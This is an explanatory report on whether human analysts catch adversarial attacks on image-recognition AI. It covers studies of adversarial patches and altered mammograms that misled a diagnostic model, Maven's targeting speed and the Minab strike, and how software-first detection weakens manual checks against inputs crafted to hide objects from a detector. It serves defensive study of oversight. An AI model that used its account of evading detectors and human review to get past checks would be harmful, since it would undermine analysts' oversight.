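How easily people can spot an attack depends on how it was made. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning viewed pairs of pictures and tried to tell which, if either, contained an adversarial patch. They identified 94.5 percent of the patches made with one method, but only 4.2 percent of those made with a method designed to make patches inconspicuous. They also had a clean copy for comparison, which an analyst would rarely have.

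Expertise in reading a particular kind of image helps, but not reliably. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, used software to add or remove signs of cancer in mammograms. The altered images misled a diagnostic AI in 69.1 percent of the cases it had previously got right. Five breast radiologists viewed sets in which half the images were altered, and identified between 29 and 71 percent of the altered ones.

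Those alterations changed what the images showed, so they were more like doctored photographs than perturbations. Zhou and colleagues think experts may easily catch an attack that adds only faint noise, because the AI's answer won't match the picture. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and experts would have to form their own opinion of each picture to notice the mismatch.

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, asked 32 intelligence analysts employed by the US government to tell real photographs of people from AI-generated ones, with no time limit. The analysts were right 72 percent of the time. After a 30-minute lesson on signs such as malformed hands and inconsistent shadows, their accuracy rose by 9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 2.7 to 15.4). Most of the gain came from correctly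 identifying real photographs.

All the analysts took the lesson halfway through, so practice may account for part of the improvement. The lesson would also help little against perturbed images, because a perturbed photograph of an airfield still shows real aircraft with correct shadows.

None of these experiments gave trained imagery or radar analysts both a perturbed overhead image and a misled model's description of it. The results suggest that an analyst who studies the image will usually see what is there, but the experiments didn't measure how often a busy analyst would study it.

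### Speed and the strike on Minab

Reviewers have less time to study an image when targeting speeds up. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the war against Iran, the Maven Smart System gave senior commanders, in minutes, information that used to take hours or days. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, although many teams work in parallel and may have prepared targets in advance.

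One strike hit a school in Minab and, according to Newsweek, killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, Maven's main contractor, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, 2026, so the causes remain unconfirmed. None of these accounts alleges an adversarial input.

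If the reports are right, review failed at Minab without any attacker. Even careful reviewers who check a target against an outdated record will find that the two match. They need something independent of the record, such as a recent image, and enough time to look at it. A false description that an attacker had inserted into a target database would be just as hard to catch.

### If software makes the first pass

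Pierson, the former NGA analysis director, writes in a paper current to January 2026 that US intelligence and defense organizations still rely mainly on people to examine images. Pierson calls the slow adoption of computer vision a strategic vulnerability and wants software to do the detection by default, with analysts scanning manually only when they can justify it. Analysts would concentrate on meaning and intent, much as radiologists remain responsible for a diagnosis after software makes the first pass.

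The case for using a detector to search images is strong when nobody is attacking the software. Suppose analysts have time to open 20 percent of the images, while a detector can process them all and find 90 percent of the launchers. If 100 launchers appeared in separate images, the analysts would find about 20 and the detector 90.

If an opponent hides 50 launchers from the detector, analysts who still open a random 20 percent of the images would see 10 of them on average and have a better than 99.99 percent chance of seeing at least one. If the analysts instead spend their time on alerts and open only 1 percent of the remaining images, that chance falls to 39.5 percent. Software-first detection would find far more launchers on most days, but switching to it would also remove much of the protection against such attacks that manual scanning now incidentally provides.

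Pierson also wants analysis to start with a first layer of commercial and open-source material, then add classified intelligence for verification and context. Open-source material includes the files that an opponent can most easily alter pixel by pixel. Verification with classified sensors would catch some of these attacks, but only if it also covers places where the first layer of analysis found nothing.

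Analysts may also lose skill. Trajectory Magazine's *Human-On-The-Loop* argues that analysts who look at less imagery will become less sensitive to hard-to-detect signatures. This is a professional judgment, not a measurement. If it is correct, audits by these analysts would become less effective over time.

Having analysts manually scan a fixed quota of unflagged images would help with both problems, but it would add a lot of work. Analysts would have to open 50,000 of every million unflagged images to have a 92.3 percent chance of seeing at least one of 50 hidden objects.
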